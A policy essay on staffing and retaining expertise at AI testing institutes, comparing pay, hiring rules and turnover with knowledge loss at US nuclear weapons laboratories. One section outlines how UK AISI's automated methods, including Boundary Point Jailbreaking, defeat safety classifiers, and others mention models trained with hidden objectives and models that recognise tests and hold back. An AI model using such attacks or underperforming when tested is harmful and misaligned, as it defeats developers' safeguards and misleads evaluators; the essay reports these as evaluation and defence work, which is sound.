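Most federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, whose top salary in 2025 was $195,200, the pay for the highest step of grade GS-15 in Washington. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute (Mahmood 2026), compares this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The company figure is approximate because it comes from Levels.fyi, which collects pay reports from employees. But it is more than 2.5 times the top General Schedule salary, and the best-known researchers earn far more than the median.

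Agencies can narrow the gap a little with bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). They can also give awards of up to $10,000 without OPM approval. For someone on the top salary, a 25% bonus would bring total pay to $244,000, and adding a $10,000 award would take it past the overall limit of $250,600.

NIST can appoint senior researchers above the GS-15 ceiling through separate scientific and senior-level pay systems, or through the "excepted service", which is exempt from the ordinary hiring rules. OPM can also approve "critical position pay" above $250,600. Mahmood proposes that Congress let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on terms like those the Pentagon offers to a limited number of specialists. If the Commerce Department gave all 20 places to its testing centre, they would be enough for half the centre's current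 staff.

Both the law and the budget limit what the centre can pay evaluators. Raising 30 evaluators' salaries from $195,200 to $500,000 each would cost about $9.1 million a year in salary alone, nearly all of the centre's $10 million appropriation.

UK AISI pays most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. The top salary combines a base of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which lets the institute pay far above ordinary civil service rates without changing anyone's grade. The ceiling was also £145,000 in 2025, when the pay table on IT Jobs Watch showed a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The institute has since moved £5,835 from the allowance to the base. An employee at the top salary gained about £1,700 in pension contributions, which depend on the base, but inflation reduced the value of the salary itself.

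£145,000 is about $195,000 at the exchange rate in The Indian Express, almost exactly the American ceiling, so the top salary can't explain why Britain has so many more evaluators. Britain's larger budget explains much of the difference, and AI salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, whereas most American federal jobs require citizenship. It also offers researchers early access to models and opportunities to publish.

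Pay may matter more for how long people stay. In July 2026 UK AISI advertised for someone to work on pay and retention, which it called top priorities for its director and chief technology officer. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, offers a salary of £44,620 and mentions complex pay proposals and "non-standard reward approaches". The institute can already make exceptions at the top, where the Chief Research Officer post pays £230,000 to £240,000, but that does little to keep the engineers who maintain the tests.

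### Hiring rules, clearances and shares

Ordinary federal hiring rules require agencies to rank candidates and follow set procedures for interviews and selection. Until 2028, agencies can use "direct-hire authority" to skip most of these steps for technical AI posts, and job listings suggest that many do. Mahmood concludes that attracting suitable candidates is now harder than selecting them. UK AISI's hiring process has up to six stages, including a research interview, a technical assessment and a meeting with senior leaders.

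Security clearances cause delays that hiring managers cannot shorten. Not every UK AISI post needs clearance, but the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting usually requires ten. A foreign researcher who moved to London for a two-year job would become eligible for the lower levels at about the time the job ended. The institute could give that person unclassified work, but a much smaller group would have to run the weapons tests.

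Conflict-of-interest rules can cost a recruit more than the pay cut. Someone who joins from a developer may have to sell shares in it, or in other technology companies, and give up any later gains. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded and chairs UK AISI, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026. Before dilution, a holding worth $10,000 at the $4 billion valuation would be worth $2.25 million at $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale "expensive" but the right choice.

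Letting evaluators keep their shares would be worse than making them sell, since their findings could move the share price. A government could instead let them reinvest the proceeds in a diversified fund and defer the capital gains tax, as US rules allow for some federal employees. This reduces the cost of selling but doesn't compensate evaluators for the future gains they give up.

### Three directors in four months

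In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Donald Trump's first term, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason.

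Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been the centre's acting director since July, and in early November it still had no permanent director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October, citing The Information, that the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre has fewer than 40 people, so those three are a large part of its senior staff.

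A White House official told The Information that the move would bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. That could help recruitment, because evaluators may accept lower pay if someone powerful acts on their findings. But a candidate giving up a well-paid job will want to know who the director will be in six months. Burns's removal also gave researchers at Anthropic, one of the few places where people have the right experience, a reason to doubt that the administration would let them stay if they joined. The Associated Press does not say how many people have left or why, so any effect on departures is a guess.

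Britain's AI Security Institute has also changed leaders, though less abruptly. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as director in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In June 2026, the institute's *About* page listed Beaumont as still interim and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist, but by late November the institute was calling Irving its former chief scientist. Ilott, however, became the senior official for AI in the same government department, so the institute gained a superior who knew its work.

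### The case for tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants the American centre to recruit experts for "tours of duty". He told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, so the government needs an organisation that talented people will join for a time. He added that this takes resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His argument assumes that the government can't match private pay, that experts will come anyway for a limited period, and that their work will last after they leave.

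The claim about pay is mostly right, because no plausible budget would let a testing centre pay all its staff what developers do. But the government may not need to match developers' pay to keep people longer. At the figures above, an engineer gives up about $610,000 in salary over a two-year tour. Some people would accept losing pay at that rate for two years but not for five, and a raise of $50,000 might persuade some of them to stay for a third year.

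There is good evidence that experts will take government evaluation jobs. UK AISI has built a team of more than 100 technical staff, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many of its workers turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Xander Davies, who helps lead the misuse red team, was 25 in 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The US Tech Force, a federal programme of one- to two-year technical posts, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. This is weaker evidence, because expressing interest involves no commitment and few of the applicants will know how to test a frontier model.

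The doubtful claim is that the work survives when staff leave. Suppose that 30% of a team leaves each year and that everyone is equally likely to go. After one year 70% of the original members remain, after two years 49% (0.7 × 0.7), and after three years 34%, or about 10 people from a team of 30. The 30% is an assumption, not a measured rate for either institute.

The team can replace the other 20, but it may already have lost particular skills. If only one person knows how to run a certain test, there is a 51% chance they will have left within two years. If two people know how, and each decides independently whether to leave, the chance that both will have left is 26%, and with three people it is 13%. A small centre with one biosecurity specialist can have acceptable average turnover and still lose its ability to test AI models for biological weapons risks.

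Fixed tours are harsher than 30% turnover, because after two years nobody from the original group remains. They also leave posts empty or half-useful for much of the time. Assume that a centre takes four months to fill each vacancy and that a newcomer needs six months to become fully productive:

| Length of tour | Fully productive months | Share of the post's time | Productive evaluators in a team of 30 posts |
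|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 of 16 | 38% | 11 |
| 2 years | 18 of 28 | 64% | 19 |
| 3 years | 30 of 40 | 75% | 22 or 23 |
| 4 years | 42 of 52 | 81% | 24 |

The table omits the useful work that newcomers do while they learn, but it also omits the time that experienced colleagues spend teaching them. One-year tours seem too short under almost any assumptions. Extending them to two years adds eight productive evaluators without adding a post, while going from three years to four adds only one or two.

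People who stay very long can also fall out of date. Someone who left a developer four years ago may not know how its engineers now get the best performance out of a model. Visitors are therefore most useful for elicitation, where recent experience matters, while permanent staff could maintain the tests and the records of past evaluations. Know-how that nobody can write down would still be lost when people leave. Permanent staff also need a reason to stay, so tours of duty reduce the pay problem but don't remove it. UK AISI expects a minimum stay of only one year even from its Chief Research Officer, and the expectation isn't part of the contract.

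Some arrangements keep experience within public testing when people move. An agreement signed in May 2026 allows staff exchanges between the British and Australian institutes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. American agencies can borrow people from universities and non-profits and share the cost. Fellowships can also add to the supply of evaluators. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes the Astra Fellowship, which trains AI safety researchers and eases hiring bottlenecks. But even with a fellowship, a promising researcher needs time to become an experienced evaluator.

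### People who move to and from developers

Many evaluators have worked for a company whose models they test, and many will work for one later. It is reasonable to worry that these ties make them too lenient. The argument for hiring them anyway is that former insiders know how developers train, prompt and protect their models, and that excluding them would remove most of the qualified candidates.

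I would separate the money already earned from the job still to come, because selling shares deals only with the first.

A sceptic might say that an evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason not to embarrass it now. Short tours make this problem worse, because nearly everyone on one will soon be looking for a job. Evaluators can also be biased against a lab if they hold a grudge against it as a former employer or have friends at a rival.

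UK AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including models from its staff's former employers. This is only weak evidence against the worry that evaluators favor those employers, since a compromised tester could report several faults and play down the worst. A better check would be to have two evaluators with different backgrounds run the same test separately and compare their reports.

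A centre can also keep evaluators away from a former employer's models for a period, but this can leave a small team short of staff. If three of six elicitation specialists came from the same developer, half the group would be unavailable whenever that developer submitted a model. Paid leave before evaluators move to a developer would address conflicts of interest when they leave. Six months at the top General Schedule salary costs $97,600, so a centre with a team of 30 that lost nine people a year would pay about $880,000. That is a lot for a centre with $10 million, but less damaging than producing evaluations that nobody trusts.

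Mahmood's proposed "Tech Force Reserve", by contrast, would let its members work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. He suggests trying it at the Pentagon to help the military adopt AI, and it may suit that purpose. It would be a poor way to staff a testing centre, because a developer's current employee could end up examining a competitor's unreleased model.

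### What AI tools can take over

Evaluators already automate part of their work. An algorithm built by UK AISI's experts generated the thousands of prompts that wore down a chatbot's refusal to discuss anthrax. The institute has since gone further with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that develops attacks on the classifiers that screen conversations for harmful requests.

The algorithm's only feedback is whether a classifier flagged each attempt. This gives it little to learn from when every attempt fails, so it creates easier versions of the forbidden request. It concentrates on those near the boundary between blocked and allowed, where a slight improvement in the attack changes the result, and works up to the real request. The method defeated safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI without starting from a human-written attack. It also triggered many flags, so a developer that watches for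 patterns across conversations could catch an attacker who used it. Skilled people still had to invent the method and interpret its success.

Finding a flaw that nobody has described in advance is harder to automate. In 2025 Anthropic researchers had AI agents investigate a model that the researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Three of four human teams had succeeded in an earlier version of the exercise, though with different tools and time limits. Agents built on newer models would probably do better. Even so, evaluators testing a new model would have no known answer to check the agents' findings against, whereas the researchers had planted the flaw themselves.

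Reading transcripts looks like the best place to save labour, since evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious problem, and that an AI reader catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag about 59 transcripts, so staff would read 94% fewer transcripts. It would also miss one serious case among the 941 it did not flag. If staff checked 100 of those at random, they would have only an 11% chance of finding it.

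The AI reader may also come from the developer under test, or share the tested model's blind spots, in which case its mistakes would cluster where they matter most. A centre can reduce this risk by using models from several companies, but someone still has to notice when all of them are wrong. Evaluators learn to do that partly by reading transcripts themselves. A centre that uses AI tools for all the reading will save time at first, but a few years later it will have fewer people who can check the tools.

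## Institutional knowledge, and what nuclear weapons laboratories lost and kept

When an experienced evaluator leaves a testing body, the software, reports and written procedures stay behind, but a replacement can study all of them for a month and still be unable to do the job. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), a study of bomb designers, best explains why. It distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge, in definitions quoted by Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it without meeting. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into that form, and perhaps nobody can, so passing it on takes some personal contact.

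The US weapons laboratories stopped explosive nuclear testing, their most informative kind of test, in 1992. The government has since spent billions of dollars a year to preserve the knowledge that testing used to supply, but the laboratories still lost some of it. Economists have tried to measure how fast ordinary manufacturers lose knowledge, and their estimates vary widely.

### What evaluators know and have not written down

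Much of the skill of elicitation lies in knowing when to stop. A guide can list the prompts, tools and settings that worked on the last model. But suppose a new model fails a hacking task 30 times in a row. A beginner with the guide records that the model can't do the task. An experienced evaluator, who has seen many near misses, reads a few of the attempts, notices that the model reaches the final stage and then runs out of steps, and raises the step limit.

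A score of zero is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but the simulated network may also have crashed, the scoring program may have rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format, a safeguard may have cut the attempt short, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. A testing body should turn these causes into a checklist, but the list will contain only faults that somebody has met before, and a new model can easily bring a new one. To catch a new fault, evaluators depend on a sense that the result looks wrong, which prompts them to read the transcripts before they report the score.

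Evaluators also learn which questions a developer's staff will answer. An engineer may confirm within the hour that the company changed the model overnight, while a question about training data may go to the lawyers and not be answered until after the launch. The people who met every week during UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 presumably learned much of this about each other. A written list of contacts preserves little of this knowledge, and it is lost when someone on either side changes jobs. The essayist kingcnut argues in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* that firms lose more expertise in layoffs than they expect, because some of it lies in the links between people, tools and tasks.

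Some of this knowledge is tacit only because nobody has had time to write it down, and a testing body can fix that with little effort. Evaluators can also build some of what they know into software that other institutes can run, but those institutes still need someone who understands it. kingcnut retells an example from the early American textile industry. Moses Brown owned a flawed spinning machine based on an English design and had nobody who could operate it. Production had to wait until Samuel Slater, who had worked with the English machines, arrived and repaired it. Similarly, an institute that downloads another's test software may have nobody who can explain a strange score the first time a new model produces one.

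### A model of forgetting

Economists who study factories treat experience as a stock that drains away unless new work refills it. The standard equation is

K(t) = δK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of experience at the end of a period, q(t) is the amount of work done during it, and δ is the share of the old stock retained from one period to the next. If δ equals 1, K is the total of all the work the organisation has ever done. If δ is lower and the amount of work stays constant, K approaches q/(1 − δ), the level at which gains and losses balance.

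A hypothetical testing centre completes ten evaluations a quarter and retains 90% of its experience from each quarter to the next. Its stock of experience settles at 10/0.1 = 100 units, where the ten units gained each quarter replace the ten lost. After reaching that level, the centre loses access to models for a year.

| Point in time | Stock of experience |
|---|---|
| Before the break | 100 |
| After four idle quarters | 66 |
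| After four quarters of renewed work | 77 |
| After eight quarters of renewed work | 85 |
| After nineteen quarters of renewed work | 95 |

After a year of idleness, the centre needs almost five years of normal work to recover to 95% of its earlier level. To recover fully within one year, it would have to complete between 16 and 17 evaluations a quarter, about two-thirds more than before the break.

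After an idle spell and an equally long spell of renewed work, the centre's stock is always at least 75% of its old level. If a share x of the stock survives the idle spell, the shortfall is 1 − x. The renewed work multiplies that shortfall by x, so the stock ends at 1 − x(1 − x) of its old level, and x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter. A centre that forgot very quickly would lose almost everything in the idle year, but by the same equation it would be back near its old level after a year of work.

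That is too optimistic, because it assumes that the centre can resume at ten evaluations a quarter. A team that has lost a third of its experience will probably work more slowly. If its output falls in proportion to its stock of experience, it completes 6.6 evaluations a quarter, which only replaces the 6.6 units it forgets, and its stock stays at 66 indefinitely. Real teams probably fall somewhere between full output and this proportional drop. The closer a team is to the proportional drop, the more it needs outside help, such as experienced recruits or staff on loan from another institute.

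The equation also spreads the loss evenly, whereas a small team can lose a whole skill when one person resigns.

### How fast organisations forget

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used records from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. They found that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly, and that a firm's total past output greatly overstates how much of its learning survives. The total of 40 evaluations that NIST published for CAISI likewise overstates how much CAISI still knows from doing them. César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet*, as summarised by kingcnut, puts the shipyards' loss in that study at 15% to 25% a month. At 25%, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep about 3% of what it knew.

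Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. His estimates imply that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated production experience a month, or 39% a year. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next. The second finding is more relevant to AI evaluators, because the systems they test change with every release.

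Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates of forgetting at the shipyards than earlier studies had, and concluded that the rates "may well be zero". He used primary records in the National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours for each one, and in cruder data the extra hours look like forgetting. Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates at 3% to 6% a month and says that an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year.

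Other economists have challenged the aircraft evidence. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed the MD-80 airliner's costs at its maker, McDonnell Douglas. They first looked at strikes, when production workers go home but supervisors and managers stay. If the organisation itself forgot, costs should have stayed high after a strike. Instead, costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal for both the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011. The economists then built a model that included parts shortages, strikes, and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes, and it closely matched the MD-80's costs without any organisational forgetting. For the L-1011, they used a substitute for missing data on parts shortages, so their criticism of that result is less secure.

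| Study | Industry | Retained each month | Left after a year without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Wartime shipyards | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | About 96% | About 61% |
| Thompson, on Hidalgo's figures | Wartime shipyards | 94–97% | 48–69% |
| Thompson, lowest estimate | Wartime shipyards | About 100% | Nearly all |
| Invented testing centre | AI evaluation | 96.5% | 66% |

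The oldest and most alarming estimates are the weakest, since Thompson studied the same industry with better data. The rate of loss assumed for the invented centre is moderate because it is close to Benkard's and within the range that Hidalgo attributes to Thompson, though a sceptic could reasonably choose a slower rate.

Losses of knowledge may still be larger in evaluation than in manufacturing. A shipyard that forgets needs more hours per ship, which shows up in its accounts, but an evaluator who has forgotten something can work at the old speed and miss more. Knowledge of AI models also goes out of date even if nobody forgets anything, because a method for drawing out one model's abilities may be useless on its successor. If another 10% of the centre's remaining experience became obsolete each quarter, it would retain 81% instead of 90%, and the same ten evaluations a quarter would support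 a stock of experience equivalent to 53 evaluations instead of 100.

In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet separated the knowledge ambulance companies lost when people left from what they lost as the skills of those who stayed faded. Departures had twice the effect. If the same split held at the invented centre, departures would account for about 6.7 of the 10 points lost each quarter. If nobody left, the centre would still have 87% of its experience after an idle year, compared with 66%. Ambulance crews do very different work from machine learning engineers, so the two-to-one ratio is only suggestive, but it is a reason to spend on keeping people before refresher courses.

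### When the weapons laboratories stopped testing

The US carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992. Congress then imposed a moratorium, which later presidents extended. The tests showed whether a design worked, and they also trained the designers. A designer predicted what a device would do, and the test showed within a fraction of a second whether the prediction was right.

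In 1993 Congress directed the Energy Department to set up what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain existing weapons without nuclear explosions. Scientists take weapons apart to look for signs of ageing, run laboratory experiments, and combine the results with data from past nuclear tests in large computer simulations. The directors of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test.

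The anthropologist Gusterson (2005), who has studied weapons scientists, describes how the staff who stayed tried to train a new generation on devices they could not test. The work shrank in that designers no longer saw new weapons built and worried about changes as small as a new glue in an old one. It also became harder, because they had to explain the ageing of weapons they could not detonate and apply modern physics to test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades.

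### Can a weapon be uninvented?

The argument that weapons knowledge can decay starts with how people underestimated the difficulty of designing the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Producing the nuclear material looked like the difficult part. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

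Britain sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war but did not test a bomb until 1952. If the essential knowledge were all explicit, a later country with good information should have been able to copy the first one quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer from this history and from designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial. They conclude that if design stops and no new generation learns from the old one, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

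That qualification is important because the physics would remain in the textbooks, and the second inventors would know from the start that success was possible. Slow progress in later countries' weapons programs also has other explanations, including secrecy and shortages of money and material, so it is imperfect evidence of how much knowledge was tacit.

The laboratories' supporters reply that stewardship has deepened understanding of the weapons without explosive tests. Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, said in 2015 that the laboratory directors believed they understood more about how the weapons work than during the years of testing. Explosive tests could show that a weapon still worked on a given day, but they were a poor way to learn how it would age. Supporters can point to the weapons' plutonium parts, which officials had worried might last only about 45 years. In 2006, after years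 of laboratory study, a review by the independent JASON group of scientists concluded that most of these parts would last a century or more.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of knowledge. Stewardship improved scientists' explanations of existing weapons, while MacKenzie and Spinardi were concerned with the ability to design and build them, which the laboratories practised much less after 1992. A laboratory could well gain the first kind of knowledge while losing the second. Nobody can now use a nuclear test to check the directors' claims about their own understanding, and their institutions have a large financial interest in the programme. The plutonium finding is better evidence because outside scientists reviewed it.

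An AI evaluator is in nearly the opposite position. A testing centre with access to a model can run another attempt at any time, so it has no shortage of practice, but it lacks a reliable answer to compare its conclusion with. If the centre reports that a model can't plan a cyberattack, it may learn that it was wrong only when somebody outside succeeds, months after the release, or it may never learn. Staff can therefore do many evaluations and still gain little judgement. In the forgetting model, q can be high while each unit adds less to K than it seems to.

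### The material that nobody could make

The clearest case of lost knowledge at the weapons complex involved manufacturing Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76 warhead on the US Navy's Trident missiles. In the 2000s, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the complex, set out to refurbish these warheads and needed more Fogbank. The complex had last made it in the 1980s.

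NNSA could not simply restart production of the material. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes a 2009 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, which reported that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. According to GAO, the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems with this one material, almost seven times the annual grant of the American AI testing centre.

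GAO found that the agency had foreseen the danger of delays and extra costs with Fogbank and had a strategy for avoiding them, but failed to carry it out effectively. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames terrible management and rejects the idea that the weapons complex lacked expertise. It was responding to a newspaper account that blamed the retirement of Cold War scientists. That account supports the case for spending more on the laboratories, which the group has reason to resist.

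Both explanations have merit. Management failures explain why a known risk turned into a year's delay, but there would have been less to manage if somebody had still known how to make the material. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said that retirements after it closed the old plant had complicated the work. According to a later Los Alamos account, the original workers had also not fully understood which features of their process made it work. If so, better records would have helped less than the audit suggests, because the workers could not have written down what they didn't know they were doing.

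NNSA says it solved all the problems, with help from other weapons sites and private companies, and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. The knowledge was therefore recoverable, though expensive to recover. NNSA could also compare the new material with the old, which was still in its warheads. An AI testing body might not have that advantage. If a centre has lost the people who ran an evaluation in 2025 and the developer has since withdrawn the model, the centre can't check a new team's work against theirs.

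### Warnings and slow responses

In December 1993, less than 15 months after the last test, the federal safety board for defence nuclear sites formally recommended that the Energy Department act to keep access to people with weapons expertise. According to the dates in the department's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*, the secretary responded within two months, but the plan for carrying out the recommendation took until February 1996, and the board did not close the matter until April 1999. An AI testing centre that lost a tenth of its remaining experience each quarter, and did no new work, would lose about 60% of it in the 26 months between the recommendation and the plan.

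Congress asked for a broader study of the same problem. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, retired admiral H.G. Chiles, was charged with producing a plan for recruiting and retaining weapons staff. It warned that the workforce was ageing and that the weapons complex needed to hire successors while experienced people were still there to teach them.

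The warning did not bring quick results. Two years later the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001), chaired by the former weapons designer John Foster, reported "deep morale and personnel problems", growing deficiencies in the production plants and further schedule delays. In 2008 Chiles led a Pentagon task force on nuclear deterrence skills. It made 23 major recommendations and found fault with every organisation involved, including Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One recommendation was an exchange programme between the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NNSA to keep the remaining talent in the field.

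These reports cannot show how much expertise the country lost, because a commission set up to study a skills shortage is likely to report one. They are better evidence of how slowly the problem was addressed. Outside panels were still telling the weapons complex to retain its experts 16 years after the last test, even though it had a permanent mission, several billion dollars a year and powerful supporters in Congress. The American AI testing centre has none of those advantages.

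### How soon could testing resume?

Throughout the moratorium, the government has also paid to keep the Nevada test site ready for use. Official policy from the mid-1990s was to be able to resume testing within two to three years. The George W. Bush administration tried to shorten this to 18 months. By the late 2010s NNSA had stopped giving a single answer, and its plans distinguished between kinds of test:

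| Kind of test | Time needed after a decision |
|---|---|
| A simple explosion, with waivers of some normal procedures | 6–10 months |
| A fully instrumented test | 24–36 months |
| A test to develop a new capability | About 60 months |

A simple nuclear test explosion would send a political message, but scientists would learn very little from it. Preparing a test that produces good data would take about four times as long, because the site would need diagnostic equipment and people who can use it. Finding those people gets harder every year, since a scientist who joined a laboratory at 25 in the last year of testing is now about 59.

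These estimates became topical in late October 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which runs the Nevada site, would have to carry out any explosive test. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would involve other parts of the weapons and no nuclear explosions. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, estimated that a contained underground test would take at least 36 months to prepare. His organisation opposes testing, but his estimate matches the upper end of NNSA's range for an instrumented test, and a presidential order would not have shortened the preparation by much.

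AI testing bodies would benefit from similar separate figures. A centre might be able to run an existing set of questions on a new model within two days, set up a full cyber evaluation with proper elicitation in six weeks, and need a year to build tests for a risk it had never studied. Officials who hear only that the centre is "ready" may expect results in two days when they need an evaluation that takes six weeks to set up. The centre could also measure these times in drills, whereas NNSA cannot set off a nuclear explosion as a drill.

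### Practices that kept knowledge alive

Mentoring has the strongest support, because knowledge that people can't write down has to pass between people who work together. The successor has to start before the expert leaves, but public budgets seldom pay for two people in one job. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a post, three months of overlap for nine departures a year would cost about $790,000. That is about 8% of a $10 million grant, but less than the cost of losing a test. In the aircraft factory strikes, supervisors and managers stayed, and costs soon returned to normal after the workers came back. This suggests that a centre that has to shrink should protect the few people who understand how its evaluations fit together, even if it then has to bring in temporary engineers for the rest of the work.

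AI evaluators could train newcomers with an exercise from the nuclear weapons laboratories, where new designers have practised by simulating old tests and comparing the results with what the instruments recorded. An AI centre could give a newcomer the transcripts of a past evaluation without the conclusions and ask which failures came from the model and which from a broken test. The people who ran the evaluation could then review the newcomer's answers. This takes a few days of work and needs no access to the model. The original team may have been wrong, so the centre should also use cases with a known answer, such as models with planted flaws.

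The weapons complex's archives cost little to keep but were easy to neglect. Fogbank's makers left too few records, while the test data in the filing cabinets Gusterson describes survived and became valuable once better computers could use them. The laboratories also recorded interviews with retiring experts, which capture some of the reasoning that reports omit. For AI evaluation, the most useful records are probably those staff are most inclined to throw away: failed prompts, versions of the software that gave odd scores, and the reasons for excluding a result. A final report usually contains none of these. Evaluators should also keep complete transcripts, because a later team may recognise a behaviour that nobody knew to look for at the time.

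Keeping evaluation transcripts is difficult for two reasons. Transcripts from weapons-related tests can contain dangerous information, so an archive of them needs strict security and becomes a target. Developers may also want a testing body to delete confidential material when an evaluation ends, which protects the company's secrets but destroys records the evaluators could learn from. A reasonable compromise would let the testing body keep the transcripts on a secure system for its own use, and would require the developer to preserve an old model for a few years so that a new team can repeat an earlier evaluation. Preserving the model would take storage space and occasional computing time, which cost little compared with training it.

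None of these practices replaces continued real work. Since 1997, the weapons laboratories have carried out more than 30 "subcritical" experiments in Nevada, which use nuclear material without producing a nuclear explosion. These provide data and keep crews in practice at preparing and instrumenting an underground experiment. Similarly, builders reconstruct Japan's Ise shrine every 20 years, kingcnut notes, partly so that one generation can pass its techniques to the next. The interval couldn't be much longer, since a carpenter needs to be there once as a learner and again as a teacher. AI evaluators stay in their jobs for far less time, so each important test probably needs a full run every few months.

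Even a little evaluation work during a year without normal access helps preserve capacity. If the hypothetical centre had completed two evaluations a quarter that year, its stock would have fallen to 72 instead of 66, and with five a quarter it would have stayed at 83. A centre cut off by developers could do some of this work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Staff would keep practising elicitation, maintain the simulated networks and notice when a test broke. They would still lose their contacts at the developers and have to rebuild them when access returned.

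## Why tests wear out and what it takes to renew them

A testing centre could lose capacity even if it kept all its staff and records, because its tests become less useful over time. Models improve until they pass nearly every test, and test questions turn up in their training data. Strong models also run into mistakes in the tests that weaker models never reached, and some models can tell a test from real use.

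The clearest record of this wear comes from METR, an independent research group. Its main suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR uses them to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is, not how long the model can run.

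### When models pass nearly everything

The research group Epoch AI explains that a test can compare models only while their scores are in the middle of the scale. Two excellent models can both score 100%, even if one is far better than the other. Models now improve so quickly that their scores don't stay in the middle for long.

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its results and finding the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. If the model solves almost every task, that length falls among the few longest tasks or beyond them. This happened in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

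Five tasks are very weak evidence. If a model solved three of them, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Repeated attempts add limited evidence, because a model often solves a given task every time or never. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Results near the ceiling also depend more on how analysts handle the data. In March 2026 METR reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

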